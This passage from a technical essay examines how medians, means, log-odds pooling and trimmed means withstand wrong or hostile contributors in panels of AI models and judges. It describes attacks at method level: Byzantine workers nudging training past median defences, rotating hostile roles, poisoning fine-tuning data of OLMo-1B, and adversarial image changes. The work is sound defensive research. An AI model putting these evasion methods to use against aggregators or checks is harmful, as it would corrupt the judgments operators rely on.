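In the upper set, the distant half is an exact copy of the near half, so no translation-equivariant rule can identify the honest half, and all such rules break down. In the lower set, 1.51 makes the copy inexact. A rule that searches for three numbers spaced like 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 would find them in the near half and keep its estimate there. The median breaks down on both sets, so its breakdown on the lower one must come from some property other than translation equivariance. Davies and Gather suspect "invisible small print" in the theory.

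Rousseeuw was not convinced, because breakdown is a worst-case concept and one bad case is enough to prove the limit. He adds that the missing property is easy to find. If no answer moves by more than a distance δ, neither does the median. The two sets differ by 0.01 in one number, so their medians differ by at most 0.01, and if one median goes to infinity, so must the other. This seems a sufficient answer for someone choosing a rule for a panel, since the median's breakdown point follows from the position of the middle answer and does not depend on the general theory.

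Hampel replies that his original definition counts small changes to many answers, such as rounding, as well as gross errors in a few. By that definition, he guesses that the rule that searches for the pattern has a breakdown point of about 0.005, because a tiny change to 1.51 restores the exact copy. He also denies that symmetry was ever part of the idea. He had correlation in mind when he wrote the definition and saw no such symmetry there, though he concedes that breakdown points for correlation have never become popular.

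In the rejoinder, Davies and Gather accept Rousseeuw and Hampel's points about the two sets of numbers but say they meant to make a different one. In computer vision, the useful signal may be a small pattern in a picture that is almost entirely noise. Their example is the Cheshire cat's smile disappearing into random dots. A program can find the smile even though most of the dots are "wrong", as long as the noise doesn't contain a second smile. So whether a majority of wrong data makes a method fail depends on what the wrong data can look like. Davies and Gather acknowledge that they have not proved that breakdown makes no sense without symmetry, only that every attempt they know of has problems.

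The shift does not work for probabilities, because adding 0.3 to every forecast in a panel may take some of them above 1. For the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in repeated yes/no trials, Davies and Gather give the natural symmetry as swapping success and failure, which turns a probability p into 1 − p. Swapping twice returns p, so repeated swaps cannot move a result toward infinity, and rules that respect this symmetry can have a breakdown point of 1.

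## Probabilities, votes and log odds

A model's estimate of a quantity can be wrong by any amount, but a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one contributor's probability with a wrong one therefore changes it by at most 1, and the mean of n answers by at most 1/n. If a share ε of the panel is wrong, the mean moves by at most ε, which is 0.11 for one wrong contributor in nine and 0.44 for four. Because this shift is bounded, the mean of a panel's probabilities never breaks down in the literal sense.

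When a majority of models change their answers, the median can shift more than the mean. If nine models answer 0.02 and five of them switch to 1, the mean rises to 0.56 and the median to 1. For someone acting on the forecast, though, the size of the shift matters less than whether it changes the decision.

### Changing a decision

Suppose the operator of a nine-model panel acts if the merged probability is above 0.5. In case A, the honest models output 0.02 and the wrong ones output 0.99. In case B, the honest models output 0.4 and the wrong ones output 1.

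| Wrong contributors | Case A: mean | Case A: median | Case B: mean | Case B: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.02 | 0.467 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.02 | 0.533 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.02 | 0.600 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.451 | 0.02 | 0.667 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.559 | 0.99 | 0.733 | 1 |

Five wrong contributors can push the median past 0.5 in either case, but no fewer can. The mean also requires five in case A, but only two in case B.

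The mean is above 0.5 when the high answers exceed 0.5 by more, in total, than the low answers fall short of it. In case A, each honest answer falls short by 0.48 and each wrong one exceeds 0.5 by 0.49, so the mean falls on the larger group's side of 0.5. In case B, each honest answer falls short by only 0.1 and each wrong one exceeds 0.5 by 0.5, so one wrong answer offsets five honest ones. The two wrong answers exceed 0.5 by a total of 1 and the seven honest ones fall short by a total of 0.7, so the mean is above 0.5.

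The mean is therefore most exposed when the honest models are only mildly confident. That needn't be a fault in the models, since 0.4 may be the best possible forecast on an uncertain question. If the honest models all answer h and the wrong ones w, the mean crosses a threshold c once the wrong share of the panel exceeds

(c − h) / (w − h).

With a threshold of 0.5 and wrong answers of 1, it takes four wrong models out of nine to push the mean above the threshold if the others output 0.2, three if they output 0.3, and one if they output 0.45.

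The threshold matters as much as the honest answers in determining how many wrong contributors it takes to cause a false alarm. If an operator wants a warning of any risk above 0.1, a single wrong contributor in case A is enough to cause a false alarm when using the mean, which rises to 0.128. The honest models are nearly certain, but their answers are only 0.08 below this threshold. It would still take five wrong contributors to push the median above it.

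Sometimes the mean is harder to overturn than the median. If there are nine models, and the honest ones output 0.02 and the wrong ones 0.6, it takes eight wrong models to bring the mean above 0.5 but only five to bring the median above it. An attacker would answer 1, but a model that is wrong by accident may well be less confident than the honest ones.

It takes five wrong models to move the median across the threshold only because the honest models all fall on the same side of it. Suppose nine honest models answer 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.42, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. If the first one answers 1 instead, the median rises from 0.45 to 0.55 and the mean from 0.49 to 0.57, so one wrong model changes the decision under both rules.

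### Majority vote

If contributors can answer only yes or no, we can write yes as 1 and no as 0. The mean is then the share of yes votes, and with an odd number of votes, the median is the majority vote. Deciding yes when the mean exceeds one half gives the same result as the median, so the two rules no longer differ.

A majority vote can give a panel that reports probabilities the same protection as the median. If the panel is odd, rounding each answer to yes or no and taking the majority gives the same decision as checking whether the median is above 0.5, because the median is above 0.5 exactly when more than half the answers are. In case B with two wrong contributors, seven models vote no and two vote yes. The wrong contributors are outvoted because rounding removes the extra weight that their certainty gave them in the mean.

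The connection between the median and majority voting also holds for quantities. If a panel votes on whether the answer is above x, the majority says yes for every x below the median and no for every x above it. Galton had this in mind in his letter of 28 March 1907, which *Nature* printed under the heading "The Ballot-Box".

The choice of rule matters again if the merged result has to be a probability. After a vote of five to four for yes, the mean is 0.56 and the median is 1, which is far too confident for such a close vote. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) derives the best probability to report when k of n voters are attackers who know the true answer, see the honest votes and can collude. It compares each rule with an ideal observer who sees only the honest votes and knows exactly how they relate to the truth. The best rule has the smallest worst-case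 gap between its expected error and the observer's.

If error means the absolute distance from the truth, the best rule is a *trimmed mean*, which drops the k highest and k lowest votes and averages the rest. With nine votes and two attackers (k = 2), trimming a five-to-four vote for yes leaves three yes votes and two no votes, which average 0.6. Seven or more yes votes give 1, and two or fewer give 0. Dropping no votes gives the ordinary mean, and dropping four from each end leaves only the median.

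The proof assumes that honest voters are equally accurate, though their errors may be correlated, and that the share of attackers stays below a limit that depends on how informative an honest vote is. Guo and Kong find that under weaker assumptions even a small group of attackers can do serious damage. For squared error, the best rule is again a straight line with flat ends, but the slope is different. When they tested their rules on merging the outputs of image classifiers, the rules did better than majority voting and plain averaging, particularly on squared error, while majority voting also did well on absolute error. They suggest this is because squared error penalises a forecast for how wrong it is as well as for being wrong.

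### Averaging in log odds

Many forecasters average log odds instead of the probabilities themselves. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 0.85 for 0.7 and about −0.85 for 0.3. The *log-odds mean* converts every answer to log odds, averages them and converts the result back to a probability. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that for a yes/no question this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of yes, doing the same for no, and rescaling the two so they add up to 1.

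For moderate answers, the scale makes little difference. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), give the example of three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. The ordinary mean is 0.5, and averaging the log odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.489.

One extreme answer can move the mean of the log odds a long way, because probabilities of 0 and 1 are infinitely far away on that scale. Suppose eight models output 0.7 and the ninth outputs 0.000000001, or one in a billion. The log odds are 0.847 for each of the eight and −20.723 for the ninth. Their mean is −1.549, which converts back to a probability of 0.175.

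| Ninth model's answer | Mean | Log-odds mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.624 | 0.580 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.622 | 0.496 | 0.7 |
| 0.000001 | 0.622 | 0.314 | 0.7 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.622 | 0.175 | 0.7 |

The ordinary mean hardly changes after the first step, because 0.02 is already close to the bottom of the scale. The log-odds mean keeps falling with every extra zero after the decimal point, and is already below 0.5 when the answer is 0.001. One contributor can move it arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, just as one can move the mean of a quantity by any amount. In case B, a single wrong answer of 0.99 brings the log-odds mean to 0.54, whereas the ordinary mean takes two.

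An answer of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite log odds, so a program that uses log odds needs a special rule for these answers. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, set the merged forecast to 0 if at least one forecast is 0 and none is 1, to 1 if at least one is 1 and none is 0, and to 0.5 if both occur. Under this rule, a single 0 overrides eight answers of 0.7. They state the rule for all the merging methods they compare, including the median, so it would also remove the median's protection against a confidently wrong minority.

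Restricting answers to a less extreme range solves most of the problem. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting program that restricts submitted probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98. With this limit, the ninth model in the table can pull the log-odds mean no lower than 0.58. However, a model can no longer report a risk of one in a thousand, even if that is its actual estimate.

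The median of an odd panel is the same whether it is taken over probabilities or log odds, because converting between them keeps the answers in the same order. With an even panel, the midpoint of the two middle answers depends on the scale. If these are 0.6 and 0.98, their midpoint is 0.79 when averaged as probabilities, and 0.90 when averaged as log odds and converted back. Always taking the lower of the two middle answers removes the difference.

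The proof of the one-half limit relies on shifting the data, which log odds also allow, because adding any number to a probability's log odds gives another valid probability. The limit therefore applies to every rule whose result shifts by the same amount as the log odds. The median of an odd panel reaches this limit. The log-odds mean also shifts with its data, but one wrong answer can move it arbitrarily far.

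### The case for log odds

People who average log odds want extreme answers to count for more. Under Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, each piece of evidence adds to the log odds an amount that depends on its strength. A forecaster who says 0.1% when everyone else says 10% may know something important, but the strength of that evidence has little effect on the ordinary mean. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* concedes this point. Averaging 10% with 0.1% gives about 5%, and so does averaging 10% with 0.0000000001%.

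A reader of the essay tested the idea with a simulation. In the simulation, the probability of an event drifts over time until the event is settled, and each forecaster sees it once, at a random moment. Forecasters who look later know more and tend to give more extreme answers. Averaging log odds gives extreme answers more weight than averaging probabilities does, and it did better across a wide range of settings. But all the simulated forecasters are well calibrated, so an extreme answer always has good evidence behind it.

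The essay replies that an extreme probability doesn't always reflect strong evidence. An expert who knows nothing special about a coin gives any particular sequence of its next 20 flips a probability of about one in a million. An expert who gives one sequence a probability of 10% is making a much more surprising claim, even though the number is much less extreme. The essay also argues that averaging probabilities is right when one expert has all the relevant information and nobody knows which one. This also counts against the median, which may ignore that expert completely.

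Another reader gives an example in which the ordinary mean does badly. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. The mean's shift is limited to ε in absolute terms, but for a rare event even a small absolute shift can multiply the probability a millionfold. The log-odds mean is about one in 20 million, and the median is one in 100 million. But the tenth person could be the only one who looked up the answer, and the estimates alone aren't enough to tell.

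A more formal argument for log odds is that their mean has a property called *external Bayesianity*, which the ordinary mean lacks. The property requires that, if all the contributors learn the same fact, merging their forecasts and then updating the result gives the same answer as updating each forecast and then merging. The median of an odd number of forecasts also has this property when the contributors agree on how strongly the fact favors yes over no, because every forecast's log odds then shift by the same amount.

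Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that external Bayesianity is always desirable. In their example, Daniel thinks a horse probably won yesterday's race, Fang thinks it probably didn't, and they then learn that it won. Daniel now has the better record, so his forecast for today's race should get more weight, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same. Merging by the ordinary mean and then updating does increase his weight, because each person's weight is scaled by the probability they gave to the win. If Daniel had said 0.8 and Fang 0.2, equal weights would become 0.8 and 0.2.

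According to Douven, those who treat log-odds averaging as the standard method assume that the forecasts are well calibrated and independent of one another once the truth is fixed. A confidently wrong contributor violates the first assumption. Log-odds averaging treats its answer of one in a billion as overwhelming evidence, even though there may be no evidence behind it. The case for log odds is therefore strongest for panels without such contributors, or panels that limit how extreme an answer can be.

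### When a run fails

Murphy makes a practical argument for log odds. The forecasting program runs five independent attempts at each question and counts a failed attempt, such as one that hits a network timeout, as a forecast of 0.5. If the other four attempts give 0.95, the mean falls to 0.86, but the log-odds mean falls only to 0.913. A forecast of 0.5 has log odds of zero, so the failed attempt reduces the average log odds by a fifth, which changes the probability only slightly when forecasts are near 0 or 1. The median stays at 0.95, even if a second attempt fails.

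This advantage depends on what the program records for a failed run. If it records 0, as the judging software in the first section did with unreadable scores, the mean falls to 0.76. The log-odds mean falls to 0 under the convention Peng and colleagues use. If the program first raises the 0 to its lower limit of 0.02, the log-odds mean is 0.83, which is better than the ordinary mean because the four confident runs also have large log odds. The median is still 0.95 in each case, unless the program also applies Peng and colleagues' convention to the median, which would make it 0.

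Murphy calls the preference for log-odds averaging "empirical, not formal". The ordinary mean has a guarantee that the log-odds mean and the median lack. Its *Brier score* is never worse than the average of the individual forecasts' scores. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose two runs give 0.6 and 0.999 to an event that doesn't happen. Their scores are 0.36 and 0.998, which average 0.679. The mean forecast of 0.80 scores 0.639, but the log-odds mean of 0.975 scores 0.950 because the confident run has most of the influence. If three runs give 0, 0.6 and 0.6 and the event doesn't happen, the average score is 0.24 and the median scores 0.36.

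## From one wrong contributor to half the panel

As long as fewer than half the contributors are wrong, each additional wrong one can move the median only a little further. In the worst case for the nine-model panel, the lowest honest answers change to 1,000 one at a time, starting with 92.

| Wrong contributors | Honest answers left | Median of the honest answers left | Median of all nine | Mean of all nine |
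|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 to 108 | 100 | 100 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 95 to 108 | 100.5 | 101 | 200.9 |
| 2 | 97 to 108 | 101 | 103 | 301.4 |
| 3 | 99 to 108 | 102 | 105 | 401.8 |
| 4 | 100 to 108 | 103 | 108 | 501.9 |
| 5 | 101 to 108 | 104 | 1,000 | 601.9 |

Each replacement adds roughly 900 to the total of the nine answers, so the mean rises by about 100. The median moves up one place in the sorted list, because each replacement removes an answer from the middle or below and adds one above. The first four replacements raise the median by 1, 2, 2 and 3 units, which are the gaps between neighbouring honest answers. No honest answer is then left above the median, so the fifth replacement raises it to 1,000. At that point the mean is closer than the median to the true value of 100.

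If the wrong contributors had answered 109 instead of 1,000, the median would have been the same in every row except the last, and a filter that removes absurd answers would have missed them.

The damage also depends on which contributors fail. If the four highest answers change to 1,000, the median stays at 100 because none of them was below it before. The median also stays at 100 if the two lowest answers change to 1,000 and the two highest change to 0.

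### What the median does not recover

In every row of the table with a wrong contributor, the panel's median is higher than the median of the honest answers, so a wrong minority does shift the median.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) states the stronger claim as a proposition. In its system, five language models act as jurors and score an AI-written medical answer from 0 to 1 on each of seven kinds of harm. The system takes the median for each kind and flags the answer as critical if any median reaches 0.4. The proposition is right that the highest and lowest of the five scores don't affect the median if the three central scores stay fixed. It then concludes that, with at most two unreliable jurors, "the aggregated score equals the median of the remaining three reliable jurors". That is true if one unreliable score lies at each end. But if the reliable jurors give 0.1,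 0.2 and 0.3 and the other two both give 1.0, the median is 0.3, not 0.2.

Two such jurors can corrupt the verdict if the reliable jurors fall on both sides of 0.4, although Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa say they cannot. Reliable scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 have a median of 0.3, which is too low to flag the answer, but adding two scores of 1.0 raises the panel's median to 0.5. Two scores of 0 can also prevent a flag when the reliable scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The jurors in the study disagreed a good deal. Gemma 3 27B's scores for social harm averaged about twice the jury's mean, while Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B's scores for informational harm averaged 0.4 times the mean. Any one of the seven kinds of harm is enough to flag an answer, so there are also seven chances of a false alarm.

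An accurate version of the proposition is easy to prove. Suppose there are n contributors, with n odd, and k of them are wrong, where k is less than the middle position m = (n + 1)/2. At least m answers are at or below the median, and at most k of them are wrong, so at least m − k honest answers are at or below it. By the same count from the top, at least m − k honest answers are at or above it. The median therefore lies between the (m − k)-th and the m-th lowest of the n − k honest answers.

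With one wrong contributor in nine, the median lies between the fourth and fifth of the eight honest answers, ranked by value. With four wrong, it can be anywhere from the lowest to the highest of the five honest answers. A jury of five is similarly well protected against one unreliable juror, but two can move its median to the lowest or highest of the three reliable scores.

### The worst-case shift in a large panel

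For a large panel, the worst-case shift follows from the distribution of the honest answers. Let F(c) be the share of honest answers at or below c, and let a share ε of the panel be wrong, with all the wrong answers far above the honest ones. The share of all answers at or below c is then (1 − ε)F(c). The median is the point where this equals one half, so it moves to

F⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))),

where F⁻¹(q) is the value that a share q of the honest answers fall at or below. With 20 per cent of the panel wrong, the median moves from the 50th percentile of the honest answers to the 62.5th. Loh derives the formula for normally distributed answers, for which the shift is a fixed multiple of their standard deviation σ.

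The formula applies when the wrong contributors would otherwise have been ordinary members of the panel, so that the remaining honest answers still follow F. An attacker who can see the answers and choose which to replace will replace the lowest ones, as in the nine-model table. The share of answers at or below c is then F(c) − ε, and the median moves to F⁻¹(1/2 + ε), which is further than the formula gives.

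| Share of the panel wrong | Percentile of honest answers reached | Shift | Estimate from the influence function | Shift if the lowest answers are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.6th | 0.14σ | 0.13σ | 0.25σ |
| 20% | 62.5th | 0.32σ | 0.25σ | 0.52σ |
| 30% | 71.4th | 0.57σ | 0.38σ | 0.84σ |
| 40% | 83.3rd | 0.97σ | 0.50σ | 1.28σ |
| 49% | 98.0th | 2.06σ | 0.61σ | 2.33σ |

The influence function approximates the median's shift as 1.25σ times the share of wrong contributors. With one wrong contributor in eight, the limit of Hampel's "very accurate" range, the estimate is 0.157σ, which is 13 per cent below the true shift of 0.180σ. With one in four wrong, it is 27 per cent too low. An operator who wants a safe limit should use the exact formula, which is just as easy to calculate.

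If the honest answers are normally distributed, the median shifts slowly even as the share of wrong answers approaches one half. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that when k of n answers are wrong, with k between n/5 and n/2, the error is at most a constant times σ√(log(en/(n − 2k))), where e is about 2.718. If 500 of 1,001 contributors are wrong and all answer higher than the honest ones, the median is the highest of the 501 honest answers. For normal answers, that is typically about 3σ above the centre.

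Adding contributors does not reduce the shift if the share of wrong ones stays the same. The median's random error is about 1.25σ/√n, which falls to 0.14σ at around 80 contributors. In a larger panel where 10 per cent of contributors are wrong, they can cause more error than chance does.

A larger panel can even be more misleading, because its answer looks more precise. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, simulated normal samples and replaced some values with 4, which is four standard deviations above the centre. They estimated the centre with Huber's compromise between the mean and the median, and calculated the usual 95 per cent confidence interval. With a tenth of the values wrong, the interval contained the true centre 91 per cent of the time in samples of 20, but only 39 per cent of the time in samples of 200. With a fifth wrong, intervals from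 samples of 200 almost never contained it.

### Huber's optimality result

Peter Huber proved in 1964 that if fewer than half the contributors to a large panel are wrong, the median has the smallest possible worst-case shift among rules whose result changes by a constant when every answer changes by that constant. According to *CRIMED* (2023), this requires the honest answers to have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, such as the normal distribution.

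Loh sketches the proof, which resembles the one for the one-half limit. Let the honest answers be centred on 0, and let b be the median's worst-case shift. An attacker leaves the curve of honest answers unchanged below b and adds wrong answers above b until the curve to the right of b mirrors the curve to the left. This only requires adding answers, because a symmetric curve with one peak at 0 is at least as high at any distance to the left of b as at the same distance to the right. The added answers make up exactly the share ε, because b is the point with half of all the answers below it.

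The whole panel's answers are now symmetric around b. By adding wrong answers below −b in the same way, the attacker can produce the same distribution centred on −b. Any rule that shifts with its data therefore gives two results 2b apart, so at least one of them is b or more from the true centre. The median is never further from it than b.

The result covers only the most damaging wrong answers. Against four answers of 1,000 on the nine-model panel, a rule that discards distant answers and takes the median of the rest gives 103, which is better than the plain median's 108. The theorem also ignores chance error. Fraiman and colleagues looked for the rule with the shortest reliable confidence interval and found that Huber's compromise was very nearly the best. Its ideal threshold, the distance at which an answer's influence stops growing, was 1.158σ for a sample of 20 with 5 per cent wrong.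 For a sample of 500 with 25 per cent wrong, it was 0.135σ, which makes the rule nearly the same as the median. The case for the plain median is therefore strongest in large panels with many wrong contributors.

### When honest models disagree

All these limits depend on how closely the honest models agree. Suppose five honest models answer 10 and four answer 90, perhaps because the question has two reasonable readings. The median is 10. If one of the five wrongly answers 90, the median jumps to 90, while the mean moves only from 45.6 to 54.4.

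The result is still within the range of the honest answers, as guaranteed, but that range is 80 units wide. It is also impossible to identify the wrong answer, because it is identical to four honest ones.

In a large panel, if a share p of the honest models answer 10 and the other honest models answer 90, the median moves to 90 once the wrong share of the panel exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). This threshold is 10 per cent when the honest models split five to four, 17 per cent when they split six to four, and 44 per cent when they split nine to one. The median can tolerate a wrong share close to one half only when the honest models nearly all agree.

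*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which the median misses the expected answer even with no wrong contributors. If an odd number of contributors each answer +1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected answer is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, however large the panel.

An operator can check for this problem by looking at the answers near the median. If at most k answers in an odd panel are wrong, the median with every contributor honest lies between the answers k places below and k places above the observed median in the sorted list. On the nine-model panel with two wrong answers, the list is 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108, 1,000 and 1,000. The observed median is 103, so the honest median must lie in the range from 100 to 108, and it was 100. In the panel split between 10 and 90, the answers one place either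 side of the median are 10 and 90, so the operator knows that a single error could have decided the result.

### Small pushes in the same direction

A shift that is harmless on one question can matter over many. Suppose nine models answer a hundred questions with independent, normal errors of standard deviation σ, except that one model always answers higher than the rest. The median is then the fifth lowest of the other eight answers, which is on average 0.15σ too high. This is hard to notice on a single question because the median's random error is about 0.4σ. Averaged over the hundred questions, the random error falls to about 0.04σ, but the shift stays at 0.15σ.

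This could affect a company that adds up a panel's sales forecasts for hundreds of products, or a ranking that averages a panel's scores over many prompts. A judge that consistently scores one developer's model too high would raise that model's average, even if each median moved only slightly.

Researchers met the problem in distributed training, where many machines, called workers, train one model together. In each round, every worker uses a sample of data to calculate how the model's parameters should change, and a server combines these proposals to update the model. Taking a median instead of a mean was a popular defence against faulty or hostile workers. In 2019 Baruch and colleagues published an attack that gets past it. The hostile workers' proposals differ from the honest ones by less than the honest ones differ from each other, so no single round looks suspicious. But they push the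 model in a consistent direction, and over many rounds it ends up far from where it should be.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the weakness affects every rule that ignores which worker sent which proposal in earlier rounds, including the median and trimmed means. For any such rule, there are training problems on which some error remains however long the training runs. That error is at least proportional to the share of hostile workers and to the variance of the honest proposals.

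They propose that each worker submit a running average of its own proposals, known as momentum. Averaging cancels much of the random variation in the honest proposals but none of a steady push, which makes hostile proposals easier to distinguish from honest ones. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) describes a method that instead tracks each worker's total deviation from the honest median. Over T rounds, random deviations add up in proportion to √T and a steady push in proportion to T, so the method eventually marks the hostile worker and excludes it.

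Both remedies require the hostile workers to stay the same throughout. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) simulated three workers over 3,000 rounds, with one of them hostile at any time. When the hostile role moved from worker to worker, training with momentum drifted towards the wrong solution, and stronger attacks made it drift further. Karimireddy and colleagues had already noted that no method is guaranteed to reach the right solution if the hostile workers can change every round.

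A panel's operator can use the same idea by recording each model's errors once the true answers are known. A model whose answers average half a standard deviation too high looks ordinary on any one question. After 36 questions, its average error is three standard errors from zero, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

### Counting the replacements a result can survive

Often an operator needs to know only whether the result could cross some limit. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, give a simple count for an odd number T of answers. If the median is at or below a threshold, then replacing up to

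R = (number of answers at or below the threshold) − ⌈T/2⌉

answers cannot push it past the threshold. The median stays at or below the threshold as long as ⌈T/2⌉ answers do, and each replacement removes at most one of them.

On the original nine-model panel, seven answers are at or below the threshold of 104, so R = 7 − 5 = 2. This matches the table at the start of the section, where the median is 103 with two wrong contributors and 105 with three. For the panel split between 10 and 90, with a threshold of 50, R is zero. A lower limit works the same way. If the median must stay between two limits, it can tolerate as many wrong contributors as the smaller of the two counts.

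If an attacker adds answers instead of replacing them, the count is twice the number of original answers at or below the threshold, minus T, minus 1. For the nine-model panel this gives 4, which is slightly low, because a fifth added answer would bring the median to exactly 104, not past the threshold.

Hammoudeh and Lowd use the count to protect against *data poisoning*, in which an attacker alters a model's training data to change its predictions. They split the training data into separate blocks, train one small model on each and take the median of the models' predictions. Each training example belongs to only one block, so altering it can affect only one model. A prediction that survives R replaced answers therefore also survives R altered training examples, even if a single altered example can change a model's answer to any value.

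That assumption is usually too pessimistic. If an attacker must make two or more changes to a model's block before its answer crosses the threshold, the count can be raised accordingly. Hammoudeh and Lowd also developed versions in which the blocks overlap, and one without separate models, which predicts the median value of the most similar training examples.

They tested the methods on house prices, diamond prices, temperatures, life expectancy and spam detection. A prediction counted as certified only if it was guaranteed to stay close to the true value, for instance within 15 per cent of a house's price or three years of a country's life expectancy. On house prices from Ames, Iowa, and on the life-expectancy data, the best group of models certified half the test predictions against changes to 1 per cent of the training data, or about 26 of the roughly 2,600 examples in each set. This result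 relied on the adjusted count, which they tested only against an attacker who deletes examples. The method based on similar examples certified 30 per cent of the Ames predictions against changes to 4 per cent of the data.

Splitting the data has a drawback, because each model learns from less of it. With the largest number of blocks, the highest share of predictions certified was up to 28 per cent lower than the accuracy of an unprotected model trained on everything. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) questions whether splitting helps at all when the model is already robust. Against attackers who change only the labels of training examples, a single model trained on all the data had significantly higher certified accuracy than a group trained on separate blocks. The count is still exact for a given set of answers, but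 dividing the data to create more contributors can do more harm than good.

Dividing the data by column instead of by example protects against a different attacker. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) consider a network of sensors that each supply one column. Someone who controls a sensor can corrupt every training example a little, which defeats a division by example. But if each model sees different columns, the sensor affects only one model. Half the predictions survived the corruption of at least four columns in the weather data and three in the Ames data. The best earlier method tolerated one column in each.

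Voting among models trained on different parts or samples of the data is still the most popular way to provably protect against poisoning, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026). *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies it to language models, with a majority vote on each token, or piece of text. In one test, an attacker altered 10 per cent of the data used to fine-tune OLMo-1B, a small open model, so that it would bring up a chosen subject. The attack succeeded between 9 and 47 per cent of the time against a single model, depending on the subject and settings, and at most 3 per cent of the time against a group of 20. A vote among 20 models cannot guarantee this result, because that many altered examples could reach every model's training data, but real attacks can do much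 less damage than the worst case.

### Median smoothing

The contributors can also be runs of one model on slightly different inputs. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses such runs to protect object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image. An attacker can often mislead a detector with changes to the image that are too small for people to see. The paper's method, *median smoothing*, adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the detector on each and takes the median of each box coordinate.

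In this case the attacker affects every run at once, so counting wrong contributors is no help. The protection comes from the noise. If the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the altered image look much like noisy copies of the original, and the detector's outputs have a similar distribution. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise and r the size of the attacker's change, measured as straight-line distance. The median output after the attack then lies between the percentiles

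Φ(−r/s) and Φ(r/s)

of the outputs for the original image, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Chiang and colleagues used noise of 0.25 and allowed changes of up to 0.36, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. In the large-panel formula, the median reaches the 92.5th percentile when 46 per cent of the contributors are wrong.

Earlier methods of this kind took the mean of the outputs. The guarantee for a mean depends on the full range of possible outputs, so the mean works for classifiers, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, but has no guarantee when the range is unlimited. The guarantee for the median depends only on how closely the outputs cluster.

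On 5,000 test images, the standard detector YOLOv3 scored 48.7 per cent on average precision, which penalises both missed objects and false detections. Smoothing reduced the score to about 32 per cent even without an attack, and the guaranteed minimum under attack was about 4.2 per cent. The guarantee is probably very cautious, since an actual attack reduced the share of objects found by just 1.1 per cent. The method also needs 2,000 runs per image, and Chiang and colleagues say its guaranteed precision is far below what real applications require.

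Other papers have since applied median smoothing to different kinds of output. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) uses it for programs that score image quality, and *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) uses it to make hidden image watermarks harder to remove or forge. A later method, α-smoothing, trims extreme outputs and relies on how often the rest fall within an acceptable range.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, go back to using the mean. They measure how much the outputs vary under noise and how quickly the smoothed result changes with the input, and use both to bound how far an attack can move that result. In a test on estimating the rotation of handwritten digits, their guarantees covered larger attacks than those of α-smoothing. A mean can have such a guarantee despite its breakdown point of 1/n because every output comes from the same model,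 and the attacker can only make a small change to the model's input, not choose any output freely.

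## Tests on panels of language models

Acharya and colleagues tested how well panels of three AI judges withstand false scores. They collected real scores from 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) of 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. They replaced some scores with false ones, merged each panel's scores by three rules and compared the results with reference scores.

The rules were the mean, the *coordinate-wise median* and the *geometric median*. A judge gives each response a list of scores, one per attribute, such as helpfulness or correctness. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each attribute separately, while the geometric median is the list with the smallest total straight-line distance to the judges' lists. With three judges, both medians can withstand one wrong judge but not two.

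The responses came from three public collections. In HelpSteer 2, trained people rated 1,000 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated 1,000 responses from 1 to 5 on four attributes. HelpSteer 3 records which of two responses people preferred, and Acharya and colleagues converted this preference to a single number from −4 to 4. They give the size of the HelpSteer 3 set as 2,017 in one place but say elsewhere that the tests used 100, so the results for that set may be less certain.

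### Four kinds of false score

For each response, every judge had the same chance of failing, which ranged from 0 to 50 per cent in steps of 10. The wrong judge therefore changed from one response to the next, as it would if generally reliable judges failed now and then. A failing judge's scores took one of four forms:

- Zeros: every attribute gets 0, as when the parser cannot read a judge's output.
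- Inverted scores: on a scale from 0 to 4, a correct score of 4 becomes 0, 3 becomes 1, and so on.
- Random extremes: each attribute gets either the lowest or the highest score, with equal probability.
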